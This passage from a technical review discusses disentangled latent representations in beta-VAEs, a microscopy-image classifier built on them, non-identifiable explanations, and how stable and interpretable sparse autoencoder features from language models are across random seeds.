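- Higgins and colleagues compared only 51 of the 400 beta-VAEs with the alternatives, choosing them by UDR. They chose the ordinary autoencoders and VAEs by how well they fitted the data. The choice did not use the neural recordings, but it favoured beta-VAE on a score closely related to UDR.
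- The alignment score does not measure how much of a neuron's response the latents explain. A single latent explained more than half as much as the best 50-unit version of the handmade model for only about 10% of neurons.
- The pictures were cropped, front-facing, grey photographs of faces, so the match may not extend to other objects.

The study is good evidence that some neurons and some latents respond to similar properties. It does not show that the brain learns with an objective like beta-VAE's, and matching a neuron does not make a latent easier for a person to name. Latents that people can already name may instead help researchers work out what the matching neurons respond to. One neuron in the study, for example, responded differently to smiling faces.

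### A classifier for microscope images

Biologists often want to know why a program has assigned a cell to a particular class. Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, built a classifier for this purpose. Microscope images rarely come with recorded factors, so the researchers started with a version of dSprites that also varied in colour and texture:

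1. A large image encoder, pretrained on ordinary photographs, turns each picture into 768 numbers.
2. Ada-GVAE learns ten latents from these numbers, using pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one factor.
3. Beta-VAE training adapts the latents to unlabelled microscope images.
4. A small classifier predicts the type of cell or organism from the latents.

To measure the cost in accuracy, they also trained the same kind of classifier directly on the 768 numbers.

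| Images | From the 768 numbers | From ten latents |
|---|---|---|
| Plankton, lensless microscope | 99.5% | 94.6% |
| Plankton, harder collection | 97.2% | 63.2% |
| Yeast vacuoles | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Human cervical cells | 95.0% | 73.0% |

Performance fell by between about 5 and 34 percentage points. Dapueto and colleagues describe this as a good trade-off, which is reasonable for the first dataset but hard to accept for the second. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement, because reducing 768 numbers to ten would lose information anyway. A mixed code with ten latents would have been a fairer comparison.

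The latents are named after the synthetic factors. On the first plankton dataset, the size latent correlated strongly with the organism's measured area (r = −0.91; the sign only reflects the latent's direction). The colour latent correlated less strongly with the average amount of red (−0.72), and the shape latent matched a standard measure of outline less well.

In one example, Dapueto and colleagues left a plankton species, *Arcella*, out of training, and the classifier then classified it as *Euplotes* with high confidence. *Arcella*'s latents for colour and size were close to the *Euplotes* average, but those for shape and texture were far from it. A biologist could use this difference to spot an unfamiliar species.

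The study did not test whether biologists understood the latents or made better decisions with them. The researchers could measure disentanglement only on the synthetic pictures, so the names may fit the microscope images less well. The latents explain only the final classifier, not how the large encoder produced its 768 numbers.

### Equally good models with different explanations

Unlabelled data cannot determine the true factors, so two models can fit the same images equally well and still lead to different explanations. Suppose a classifier accepts a disc only if it is larger than average. If one latent encodes size and another encodes brightness, the explanation for accepting a disc is simply that its size latent was above zero.

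In the rotated code described earlier, each latent mixes size with brightness. The same classifier now accepts a disc whenever the first latent exceeds the second. This rule is right for every disc, but a reader could easily conclude from it that brightness matters. The images provide no basis for choosing one explanation over the other.

Explanations of trained networks can have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. It used strict causal tests to assess two candidate algorithms as explanations of simple networks. It found perfect implementations of both in the same network, each in several places, so the tests did not rule out incompatible explanations.

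*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this problem from ordinary estimation error, such as variation between random seeds. More data can reduce estimation error but may leave several explanations equally good. The paper also warns that being able to read a concept from a network with a linear model doesn't prove that the network uses it.

### From a few independent latents to many sparse features

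Beta-VAE was not designed for models that represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Large language models appear to do this, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. It is possible if only a few concepts are active at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, each by a direction in the plane:

$$(1,\,0),\qquad (-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Two latents can't give three concepts a coordinate each. But if at most one concept is active at a time, the direction of the activity identifies it, so a list of the three directions is enough to read the code. If all three concepts are equally active, their directions cancel and the code is (0, 0), the same as when none is active. Reading the code this way therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active together.

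A sparse autoencoder learns such a list, called a dictionary, from the activity h inside a trained model:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

The vector z has many more entries than h, and σ keeps most of them at zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a sparsity penalty. The entries of z, usually called features, do not have to be independent. Unlike a VAE trained on images, a sparse autoencoder describes the internal activity of an existing model, so it can in principle help explain that model's decisions.

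According to *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2022 and 2023 and applied them to a production-scale model in 2024. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in earlier tests with people, sparse features were much more likely than individual neurons to match a human concept. But Cunningham notes there is still no general theory for interpreting the features of pretrained encoders as independent factors.

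In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) worked out when each kind of code can recover the true latents in networks that learn from labels, not by reconstructing images. If a network has exactly as many neurons as relevant latents, its activity cannot be negative, and it uses as little activity as possible, the best solution gives each latent its own neuron. This result also requires the latents to follow a particular non-negative distribution.

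A sparse dictionary can recover more latents than there are neurons, provided that few latents are active at once and no two sparse combinations of them produce the same neural activity. In simulations, a dictionary learned without labels reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time, but scored considerably lower when more were active.

Sparse autoencoders and VAEs can also be combined. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies weaknesses in both and proposes a hybrid, which generally outperformed either one at the same size on images and language model activations.

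### Do sparse features pass the same tests?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied disentanglement scores to sparse autoencoders. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), then examined features from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Most sparse autoencoder features were informative about only one property, so DCI disentanglement was high. But completeness was low, because each property was spread over many features, and predicting a property as well as possible generally took about ten of them. Linear classifiers trained with labels were usually much better at finding the properties, so a sparse autoencoder is most useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

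Mueller and colleagues then changed the feature most closely correlated with each property and measured the effect on the model's final layer. The intended property changed, but so did others. For each type of sparse autoencoder they scored, the average ratio of the intended effect to the combined side effects was below 1. Changing two features together produced the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features did not cause the side effects. A feature can therefore detect a concept accurately and still be a poor way to control it. The sentences were simple and covered only four properties, but that should have made the task easier.

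Sparse features also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, not a complete list of the concepts it uses.

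Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the older model GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 30%, but the language model and dictionary size were different. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

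Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were more often about surface details, such as fragments of words. Substrings came up in the automatic explanations of 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same directions in every run, so they were not just noise. But each run divided those directions differently, which resembles the rotated latents of a VAE. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that earlier researchers got plausible explanations even from language models with random weights, so a plausible explanation of a feature does not show which division is right.

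Gerasimov and colleagues also built new sparse autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these more stable autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as ordinary ones. But a recurring feature could still mix several concepts if the same mixture fits the data best in every run.
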